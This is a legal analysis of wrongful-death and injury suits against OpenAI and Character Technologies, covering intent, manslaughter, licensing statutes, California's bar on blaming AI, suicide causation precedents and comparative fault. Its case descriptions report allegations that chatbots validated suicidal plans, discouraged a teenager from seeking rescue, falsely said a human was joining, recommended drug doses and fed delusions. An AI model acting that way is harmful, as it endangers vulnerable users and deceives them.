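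In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer had relied on wrong fare information from the airline's chatbot, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal called this a remarkable argument and ordered the airline to pay. However, the customer's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires only a careless statement, so the tribunal did not need to find that the chatbot had intended anything.

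A court applying section 401(a) would first have to find that GPT-4o acted deliberately, because an employer's liability for a deliberate act depends on an employee having acted deliberately. No American court is known to have said that a language model acted deliberately, and the standard summary of agency law treats software as a tool.

To address this problem, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose objective standards in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). Courts would either ascribe an intention to the software or ask whether it, or the people using it, behaved reasonably. They warn that companies might otherwise use AI to avoid laws that depend on intent. For example, two crisis lines could produce identical transcripts, but only the one with human staff would risk violating section 401(a). However, a judge who ascribed an intention to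 GPT-4o would be extending a felony by analogy, which judges are generally reluctant to do. The families can already sue OpenAI for negligence and have a court decide whether it behaved reasonably.

#### The design as the deliberate act

The Shamblins use this approach. According to McGuireWoods, they allege that OpenAI deliberately encouraged suicide by designing ChatGPT to stay engaged with suicidal users, validate their thinking and praise their preparations. This theory has the advantage of not requiring the chatbot itself to act deliberately, because it attributes the deliberate act to the people who built it.

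Claims that require intent depend on what people at the developer deliberately did. A brewer who decides to make strong beer has not decided to cause drunk driving, even if he could have predicted it. Similarly, OpenAI may have deliberately made GPT-4o agreeable without deliberately encouraging anyone to die. The intentional-misconduct theory in *Raine* has the same limit, because a company can change a rule on purpose without wanting the result.

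The families could try to establish intent with a principle from tort law, under which a person generally intends a result if he knows that it is substantially certain to follow from what he does. Given OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, a lawyer could argue that the company knew some harmful replies were inevitable. But the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, advises courts to limit the principle to harm to a particular victim or a small group. In its example, a developer who puts up a tall building can confidently predict that some workers will be hurt, but he does not intentionally injure them. OpenAI's position, with hundreds of millions of users, closely resembles that developer's, which weakens the families' argument.

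A Singapore case, *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), offers some support for looking at the designers' state of mind. Trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and one side claimed that the other had known of the mistake. The programs could not know anything, so the Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known and believed, from the time he wrote the software until the trades. But his program did exactly what its code specified, so the court could infer a good deal about each trade from his beliefs. A court could infer much less about GPT-4o's replies to Zane from what OpenAI's engineers expected of the model in general.

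One allegation in *Shamblin* could involve human intent. The Shamblins allege that ChatGPT displayed a message saying it was handing the conversation to a human, when no human was there. If an employee wrote that message as fixed text, knowing it was untrue, then a person deliberately told suicidal users something false, though this would still fall short of encouraging suicide. If the model made the message up, the Shamblins would still have no human intent to point to. OpenAI's records should show whether the message was fixed text or the model's own output.

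The design theory would be strongest against a company that learned its model was urging users to die and left it running. Even then, it would be easier to prove that the company was indifferent than that it wanted anyone to die.

### Manslaughter requires less

Indifference can be enough for involuntary manslaughter under section 192(b) of the California Penal Code, so the prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone wanted a death. The crime covers an unintended killing caused by a lawful but dangerous act done "without due caution and circumspection". Courts require criminal negligence, meaning conduct so reckless as to be incompatible with a proper regard for human life.

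Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes the alleged manslaughter as "deploying the product". This avoids most of the trouble with section 401(a), because OpenAI itself knowingly released GPT-4o. A California appeals court held in *Granite Construction v. Superior Court* (1983) that a corporation can be prosecuted for manslaughter. In 2020 the utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter after its equipment started the Camp Fire, and those charges did not depend on the equipment having any intent.

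The best-known manslaughter case about encouraging a suicide came from Massachusetts, which had no law like section 401(a). In 2014 Michelle Carter, who was 17, spoke by phone to her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, during his suicide attempt. When he broke off the attempt, she told him to go back. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the state's highest court upheld her conviction, which rested on that instruction and on her failure to call for help. A chatbot's messages on a user's last night can look very similar to Carter's words, but Carter knew what Roy was doing as she spoke, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have been aware of Zane's conversation. The Shamblins would have to show that the earlier decision to release GPT-4o was reckless, and would need the same evidence of rushed testing that the Raines rely on.

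Using manslaughter as the basis for negligence per se has the same drawback as using section 401(a). Criminal negligence is a more serious form of negligence, so parents who proved it would already have shown that OpenAI was careless and would not need a presumption.

### Licensing laws

Practising medicine without a licence is illegal even with good intentions, so a family that relies on a licensing law can largely avoid the question of purpose. Lines cites California's ban, section 2052 of the Business and Professions Code, and pleads all four elements of negligence per se. He alleges that ChatGPT explained his nerve pain, called it a "good sign" and advised him on his medication.

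*In re Reynoso* (2007) is a useful precedent for treating automated advice as the company's own. The Ninth Circuit considered a website that filled in bankruptcy forms and chose which of a customer's assets to claim as exempt. It held that the company behind the website had practised law without a licence in California, even though software gave the advice.

Steps 2 and 3 are the problem for Lines. The licensing law exists to protect patients from bad medical care, but he attributes his suicide attempt mainly to replies that fed his religious delusions. He would have to show that advice about nerve pain contributed to the attempt. His complaint also lists acts that would disqualify OpenAI from an exemption to the licensing law, such as telling a patient to stop taking prescribed drugs, but then states that OpenAI "did not" do them, which seems to be a slip.

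Licensing claims fit better where the advice itself was lethal. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes a complaint over the death of a user named Sam. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT "engaged in the unlicensed practice of medicine" by recommending doses. Field (2026) reports that the parents of Bowen Wan, who died after coming off her epilepsy medication, make a similar allegation about the schedule ChatGPT designed for her. The Shamblins allege unlicensed psychotherapy, but they bring the claim under the Unfair Competition Law, so it too could bring only refunds and court orders.

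Lines also cites a newer statute, section 4999.9, which concerns AI systems that imply their advice comes from a licensed human professional. It took effect around 1 January 2026, after his suicide attempt in March 2025, so OpenAI could not have broken it at the time. The replies he complains of most also presented GPT-4o as God rather than as a doctor.

Section 4999.9 makes existing bans on pretending to hold a health care licence enforceable against a person or entity that "develops or deploys" the system. The legislature itself attributed the system's conduct to those who develop or deploy it. It has not done this for section 401(a), and OpenAI can argue that a court should not do it instead.

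California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing output that encourages suicide, and it lets people injured by a violation sue. A family suing under that law would have to show that the operator lacked a proper protocol, which is far easier to prove than that the operator wanted someone to die. The law took effect too late to apply to the 2025 deaths, and OpenAI may dispute that ChatGPT is a companion chatbot.

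### Two claims about intent in *Garcia*

Judge Conway has come closest to ruling on these questions, but she did not have to decide whose intention counts. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia based her negligence per se claim on a Florida law against sexual exploitation of children online. The law applies to a person who "intentionally" simulates sexual activity live over the internet and who knows or should know that a viewer is under 16. Garcia relied on sexual exchanges between Sewell and some of the characters.

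The word "intentionally" raises the same problem as "deliberately" in section 401(a). Any simulated sexual activity was in a character's replies, which no employee of Character Technologies had chosen. The company instead argued that Garcia had not described any such activity. Judge Conway found that both sides had offered only conclusory statements on this, and she let the claim proceed. Families can cite her ruling as an example of such a claim surviving, but not as support for the view that a developer intends what its model writes, because nobody asked her to consider that question.

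Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress was the only one of her claims that Judge Conway dismissed outright. Despite its name, the claim can succeed if the defendant was reckless, so it might have produced a ruling on Character Technologies' state of mind. But Judge Conway rejected it for other reasons. Florida law requires outrageous conduct, which in her view "typically requires offensive physical contact", and Sewell's only contact with the characters was through his phone and other devices. The conduct was also directed at Sewell rather than his mother, who was not present and did not know about it.

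Those obstacles may not stop a user suing for his own distress in California, where outrageous conduct need not be physical. Paul Hebert, who says ChatGPT harmed him psychologically over several months, included emotional distress among his claims in May 2026, according to Tech Observer. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to respond to four notifications about suicide in 2025. If people at the company read those notifications and did nothing, he would have evidence of recklessness that does not depend on what the model generated.

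### California's bar on blaming the AI

In 2025 California passed Assembly Bill 316, which added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code. Since 1 January 2026, the section has barred developers from arguing in court that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The section leaves OpenAI most of its defenses. A developer can still argue that its system did not cause the death, that it could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly or wholly at fault. In *Raine*, OpenAI could still blame Adam's earlier illness, his alleged misuse of ChatGPT and the people who missed his distress. But it could not present GPT-4o as an independent actor whose choices break the causal link between the company and the death.

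The section also does not attribute a model's words to its developer or treat the developer as having intended them, which limits its value for section 401(a). If OpenAI says that no one there chose the replies Zane received, his parents could object that this is the forbidden argument in other words. OpenAI could answer that it is only denying that it acted deliberately, which the Shamblins have to prove. OpenAI has the stronger argument, because the legislature removed a defence but did not relieve plaintiffs of proving the elements of their claims. The bar should help families more in negligence, where a jury might otherwise think that a company can't be careless about something it did not control.

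It is uncertain whether section 1714.46 covers deaths in 2025. Under section 3 of the Civil Code, no part of the code is retroactive unless expressly declared to be, and section 1714.46 has no such declaration. The families could reply that the section regulates what a defendant may argue at trial, and that these trials have yet to happen. California courts do apply new trial procedures to past events, but OpenAI would say that losing a defence changes the legal consequences of what it did in 2025. The families' more persuasive reply is that the section may only confirm existing law in product cases, since a carmaker could never escape liability by saying that the brakes had failed of their own accord.

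No court is publicly known to have ruled on the section in a chatbot suicide case, although Kristie Carrier and Lines both cite it. The parents of Mathias Habib should have less trouble with the dates. His conversations about suicide began in January 2026, so if California law governs their claim, the section was in force throughout those conversations.

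## Whether the user's suicide breaks the link to the company

A family that proves the chatbot was defectively designed or the company was careless must still show that this caused the user's suicide. American courts long treated suicide as an independent intervening act, meaning a new cause that breaks the chain of causation between the defendant's conduct and the death. If that rule still applied without exceptions, no developer would be liable for a user's suicide, however bad its chatbot's output was.

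### The traditional rule and its exceptions

The leading California decision is *Tate v. Canonica*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1960. Justin Tate's widow and children alleged that he killed himself because the defendants had threatened and accused him in front of friends and business associates. The court rejected the defendants' argument that suicide always breaks the causal link between a defendant's conduct and the death. It thought the older cases reflected English law, which treated suicide as a felony and confiscated the dead person's goods. Suicide has never been a crime in California, so the court felt free to write new rules.

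Under its rule for negligence, liability depends on whether the victim could have stopped himself. If he could still understand the act and decide against it, the suicide breaks the chain of causation. But the defendant may be liable if the negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse, even if the victim knew what he was doing.

The rule for intentional wrongs is much harsher on defendants. Someone who meant to cause serious distress is liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, even if the victim could have stopped himself and no one could have foreseen his death. But the court excluded deliberate acts that were not meant to injure, which include most of what the families allege about OpenAI, such as its decision to change the rules on conversations about self-harm.

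The court also noted an exception for defendants with a special duty to the person who died. A hospital that takes in a suicidal patient and fails to guard him can't use his suicide as a defense, because preventing it was the hospital's job. Some states have applied a similar rule to saloonkeepers who sold a man too much alcohol.

The negligence rule is a serious obstacle for families whose relatives planned their deaths. Adam Raine, for example, discussed his plans with ChatGPT over several months. In *Corales v. Bennett* (2009), the Ninth Circuit applied *Tate* against the family of a 14-year-old who killed himself after a vice-principal threatened him with punishment, because the family had no evidence of an uncontrollable impulse. But planning does not automatically defeat a claim. *Tate* relied on a 1943 case in which a man killed himself about nine years after an injury, and the judges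 treated his suicide as involuntary even though they accepted that he usually behaved rationally.

Small differences in wording could matter to a jury. In *Grant v. F. P. Lathrop Constr. Co* (1978), a California Court of Appeal case, the trial judge had read jurors the negligence rule almost word for word, but said "mental condition" instead of "mental illness" in the part about uncontrollable impulses. He then granted the defendant a new trial, partly because of that instruction. Families would prefer the broader phrase because a teenager's dependence on a chatbot is easier to describe as a condition than as an illness.

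In *Tate*, the California Court of Appeal expressly left undecided whether even a voluntary suicide breaks the causal chain if it was a foreseeable result of the defendant's wrong. This may be the plaintiffs' best opening. A security firm that forgets to lock a warehouse can't treat a burglary as an unexpected new cause, because the lock was meant to prevent burglary. Similarly, safeguards against self-harm exist because some users are suicidal. If OpenAI carelessly weakened them, the decision was careless because it risked this kind of harm.

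### What *Nally* means for a chatbot used as a confidant

The hardest precedent for the families to overcome is probably the California Supreme Court's *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old member of a Los Angeles church, talked to its pastors about his depression. He survived a suicide attempt in March 1979 and told two of the pastors in hospital that he was sorry it had failed. They did not pass this on. He killed himself about three weeks later, and his parents sued the church for failing to prevent it.

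The court held that the pastors owed Nally no such duty. California had imposed a duty to prevent suicide only within special relationships, chiefly between a hospital and a patient in its care, and the pastors had no control over Nally's surroundings. Knowing he was in danger did not by itself create a duty. The court also feared that liability would discourage people from offering free or religious counselling, and thought the link between the pastors' conduct and the death was "tenuous at best". Five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined Nally in his last weeks, and his parents had refused to have him committed.

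OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT, like the pastors, is a confidant without custody of anyone. *Raine v. OpenAI* itself describes it as having moved into "the role of confidant and therapist". If a pastor has no duty to prevent the suicide of a young man who tells him he wishes he had died, it is hard to see why a software company should have one merely because its user typed something similar.

The argument is much stronger against a claim that OpenAI should have rescued Adam than against a claim that OpenAI made his situation worse. Nobody proved at trial that the pastors had encouraged Nally to die, whereas the Raines allege that ChatGPT's output approved of their son's plan. The California Supreme Court made the same distinction in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), requiring a special relationship before a defendant has a duty to protect someone from a danger it did not create. A developer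 that creates the danger owes ordinary care even without such a relationship.

Two of the reasons for the ruling also apply poorly to OpenAI. The California Supreme Court wanted to protect voluntary and noncommercial help, but Adam had a paid ChatGPT subscription. In a footnote, the court left open whether counsellors who "hold themselves out as professionals" could be liable. That question may matter more for Character.AI, where Sewell Setzer talked to a character described as a "licensed CBT therapist". An OpenAI spokesperson, by contrast, told reporters that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026).

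Justice Marcus Kaufman agreed with the result in *Nally* but thought the pastors owed a small duty. Their counselling guide listed suicide among the problems a pastor could treat, so in his view they had to recognise their limits and tell Nally to see a doctor. They had done so, and had not contributed to Nally's death in any legally significant way. OpenAI might have a good defence even under this stricter approach because of ChatGPT's referrals, although the referrals would not excuse any encouragement of suicide.

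Some families say that OpenAI should have alerted somebody, but even if a court treated ChatGPT as a therapist, it might not require a warning to the family. Mathias Habib's mother said that ChatGPT had 23 days "to warn a mother, but it never did", as LBCI reported. California's duty on psychotherapists to warn, which OpenAI is resisting in the Canadian shooting suits Field covered, concerns patients who threaten other people. The *Nally* court also approved an earlier decision that refused to make psychiatrists reveal a patient's suicidal thoughts to her parents.

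Mathias was 15, though, and Nally was an adult. In *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991), Maryland's highest court held that school counsellors who learn that a pupil may be suicidal must make reasonable efforts to prevent a suicide, which can include telling the pupil's parents. The court distinguished *Nally* partly because the pupil in *Eisel* was 13. California courts don't have to follow *Eisel*, but it gives the parents of younger users an argument that the Shamblins don't have.

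### How *Garcia* found a duty in the release of the app

Florida law similarly starts from the rule that a defendant is not liable for someone else's suicide unless it owed that person a duty. A defendant can take on such a duty by taking custody and control of the person. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Conway dealt with the duty argument in four steps.

1. Megan Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of Sewell.
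2. She argued that Character Technologies' control over its app, which she says targeted minors, was enough. Judge Conway replied that Garcia had cited no authority for this. Hospitals owe their duty because they can watch and restrain a patient, and an app company cannot.
3. The judge then turned to *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), in which a man operating a trenching machine struck an underground cable. The Florida Supreme Court held that anyone whose activity creates a general, foreseeable risk to others owes a duty of care. The defendant must also be in a position to control the risk.
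4. Garcia had alleged many times that the defendants knew of the app's dangers. Judge Conway concluded that by "releasing Character A.I. to the public" they had created a foreseeable risk that they could control, so they had a duty to reduce it or take precautions.

Under this reasoning, controlling the app did not make the company responsible for Sewell in the way a hospital is responsible for a patient. But the company could control the danger its product posed, so requiring it to take care was fair.

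Character Technologies' duty arose when it released its chatbot on the web in late 2022, months before Sewell started using it in April 2023. Garcia therefore did not need to show that anyone at the company knew him, or that a character's messages were the company's own statements. People decided to release the product, so nobody has to attribute a decision to the chatbot. Because this kind of duty arises from the release, it also does not require automated flags on a user's messages, though such flags are very important for showing what a company knew.

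Treating the release as the company's act makes the case harder for plaintiffs, because a longer gap between the act and the death leaves more time for other causes to intervene. A company can also argue that it should be judged on what was foreseeable at the release, before it had years of experience with distressed users. Plaintiffs could answer that each major update is a new release. The relevant acts in *Raine* would then include OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o as well as its launch in May 2024. Judge Conway did not need to consider this.

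### What causation adds to duty

The *McCain* court warned against confusing duty with causation. Duty depends on whether the defendant created a broad zone of risk, and causation on whether the defendant's conduct foreseeably and substantially caused the particular injury. For example, a company that stores explosives owes a duty to its neighbours, but it is not liable for a fire that started in somebody's kitchen. Judge Conway's holding got Garcia past only the duty question.

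Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects causation to decide the negligence and wrongful death claims against OpenAI. Under the California test from *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), the defendant's conduct must have been a substantial factor in the harm. It does not have to be the only cause or the main one, but it normally does not count as a substantial factor if the same death would have happened anyway.

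A family suing over a design feature has to prove both that the feature made the harmful replies more likely or kept the conversation going, and that those replies contributed to the death. Proof that a conversation was harmful establishes only the second point. For example, if GPT-4o would have written the same sentence with its memory switched off, the memory feature did not cause that sentence.

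An automatic stop makes the first link easy to prove, but the family must still prove the second by persuading a jury that the user would probably have lived if ChatGPT had cut him off. OpenAI could argue that he would have opened a new chat, gone to another service, or carried out his plan without any chatbot.

"Probably" is a demanding standard here. In *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), which Ayanian also cites, a California appeals court held that a widower suing over his wife's late cancer diagnosis had to show that proper treatment would have given her a better than even chance of survival. A court might not extend this medical ruling to chatbots. If it did, showing that a safeguard would have given a user a 40% chance of surviving would not be enough.

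### Two readings of Adam Raine's chats

The Raines say their son's chats show that ChatGPT deepened his crisis. In late 2024 he told ChatGPT that life seemed meaningless but that he loved his family and lived for them. When he later said he was close only to his brother and the chatbot, ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of him he let others see. His use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April. OpenAI says the same chats show that his illness began years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT repeatedly referred him to help.

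Both readings could be partly true, because a company's actions can make a person who is already ill worse. Under an old rule of tort law, the defendant has to take the victim as it finds him. A driver who carelessly hits a man with brittle bones is liable for the fractures, even if a healthier man would only have been bruised. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts therefore do not defeat his parents' claim on their own. They help OpenAI only if they show that he would have died at about the same time without ChatGPT.

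An especially important exchange for the Raines' reading is one in which Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in his room so that somebody would find it and try to stop him. According to the complaint, the chatbot's reply discouraged this and suggested making the chat "the first place where someone actually sees you". If he had left the sign and his mother had seen it, he might well be alive. Few messages in these cases are so directly connected to a missed chance of rescue.

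Yet the same exchange that best shows a reply changed the outcome could hurt the family under *Tate*, because it also suggests that the boy was not acting on an uncontrollable impulse. A boy who hopes someone will stop him has not settled on dying, so OpenAI could argue that he was still able to choose. His parents could answer that someone who asks others to stop him may ask because he can't stop himself, which is at least as natural a reading. A psychiatrist would have to help the jury decide between the two readings.

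### Evidence that could separate the readings

| Evidence | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Replays of the chats with a safeguard switched on | How often the safeguard changes the reply | What the user would have done next |
| The same messages sent to other model versions | Whether harmful replies arrived with a certain version | Which of that version's many changes produced them |
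| Medical records and witnesses | When the illness began and how it developed | Whether it would have led to death anyway |
| Comparisons of large groups of users | Whether a feature raises the risk of suicide in general | Whether it caused one person's death |

Suppose experts send Adam's messages from one evening a thousand times to GPT-4o as it was then, and a thousand times to a version with a firmer safeguard. If the share of replies approving of his plan falls from 20% to 1%, the family has strong evidence for the first link. But the replay is reliable only up to the first reply that differs from the original, because Adam wrote his next message in response to the reply he had read. The experts could have another model write his messages from there, but they would then be studying a simulated user rather than Adam.

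Two versions of a chatbot are easier to compare when the same person used both. Sam Nelson, 19, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him on drugs but began recommending doses after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, CNA reported. His chats are useful evidence of whether the new model changed the replies, although his questions may have changed too. Because he did not mean to die, his parents also avoid the suicide rule, though OpenAI can still argue that he chose to take the drugs.

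Clinical history is the obvious evidence to look for, but it is easy to read too much into it. In a 2023 survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about one in five American high school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. Nearly all of them survived, so past suicidal thoughts are a poor guide to whether a particular user would have died. A jury could learn more from a record of worsening symptoms, earlier attempts or stopped treatment.

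The Habibs, by contrast, say a police investigation found no mental illness or family conflict and named long exposure to AI-generated philosophical discussions as a contributing factor, LBCI reports. Mathias's father says that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). The word count shows what the chats were about but not how they affected Mathias, and people can hide an illness from their families and the police.

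The lack of an earlier mental illness helps the Habibs because it leaves OpenAI less to blame apart from the chats. But it may also hurt them, because *Tate*'s exception for negligence requires a mental illness that the defendant caused. If Mathias was never ill, OpenAI could say that he made a free choice. The Raines have the reverse problem, because it is more plausible that an ill teenager acted on an uncontrollable impulse but less certain that ChatGPT was the cause.

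Comparing large groups of users would help show how a chatbot's design affects suicide risk in general, and would give a rough test for individual deaths. If ten users in a million would die by suicide under one design and 15 under another, the second design is responsible for a third of the 15, so it probably didn't cause any particular death. The risk has to more than double, to over 20 in a million, before the design is more likely than not to have caused a given death. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), the Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning under California law to parents' claims that a drug had caused birth defects. Nobody has published such figures for chatbots, and a developer usually doesn't learn which of its users have died. Families will probably rely instead on the details of each case, which can sometimes show more than an average does.

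### Dividing responsibility, and the user's age

When the court decided *Tate*, a victim's carelessness was a complete defence to a negligence claim in California. Since *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), jurors have reduced the award by the victim's share of the fault, a rule that *Daly* extended to strict liability. A jury in a chatbot case can therefore award part of the damages rather than all or none.

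The reduction depends on the kind of loss. Suppose a jury values a family's losses at $10 million, with $9 million for the loss of a son's love and companionship and $1 million for financial losses. It puts 50% of the fault on the developer, 20% on the son and 30% on people outside the family. Under section 1431.2 of the California Civil Code, the developer pays only its own half of the $9 million, or $4.5 million. It may also have to pay $800,000 of the financial losses, which is everything except the son's 20%. The family would then receive $5.3 million from the developer and would have to pursue the others for their share of the $9 million.

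Insurance Journal reported that Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, complained that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else". This fairly describes several of OpenAI's defences, and any share of fault it shifts to others reduces what it would pay for the largest part of the family's loss.

Comparative fault is hard to apply to the suicide itself. If the user acted on an uncontrollable impulse, the *Tate* court thought it would be "anomalous" to blame him for the suicide. If he acted freely, the suicide may break the causal chain, and the family would then recover nothing. A jury could reduce the award for the act itself only if a court first held that a voluntary but foreseeable suicide does not break the chain. Earlier conduct, such as inventing a story to get past the chatbot's refusal, is easier to treat as ordinary carelessness. Comparative fault would not help a defendant who meant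 to cause distress, because the *Tate* court did not allow the victim's carelessness as a defence to an intentional wrong.

The user's age affects the division of fault. California jurors compare a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, knowledge and experience, so they should expect less of Adam at 16 than of Joseph Ceccanti at 48. A developer that knows teenagers use its product should also foresee that some will act rashly or lie to it. Age does not settle whether a suicide was voluntary, as *Corales* shows, but jurors may be less willing to call a 15-year-old's death his free choice. OpenAI can also argue that a user had a right to discuss dark subjects without a company interrupting him, which is more reasonable when the user is an adult.

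### Harm to the user and harm to someone else

The answer can differ between two deaths linked to the same chats. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Judge Seeborg let the federal suit by Soelberg's estate continue alongside the state suit by hers, and treated the cause of each death as a separate question. He also said that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the risk OpenAI knew or should have known about, which "may not be the same risk" for Soelberg's violence towards himself and towards his mother, as Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reported.

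*Tate*'s test for suicide does not apply to Adams, who did not die by suicide. In her case, a court would ask whether her son's crime was a foreseeable result of what OpenAI did. His own suicide may break the link between his death and OpenAI, but his estate's facts fit the exception better than those of most families because it alleges that ChatGPT fed delusions rather than despair. The estate still has to show that the chats caused or worsened his illness. *Lyons v. Open AI Foundation*, a page by the estate's law firm, Hagens Berman, says that his mental health began to decline in 2018 and that he had already shown suicidal behaviour.

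The two suits could end differently without contradicting each other. A jury might find that ChatGPT's output convinced Soelberg that his mother was trying to kill him, and so was a substantial factor in her death, but that he killed himself out of horror at what he had done. Another jury might find that OpenAI should have foreseen self-harm, which it tested for, but not an attack on a relative. Fault would also affect damages differently in each suit. If California law applies, Soelberg's share of the fault would reduce what his own estate can recover. Adams bears no fault, but OpenAI could still ask to pay only its share of the noneconomic damages for her death.
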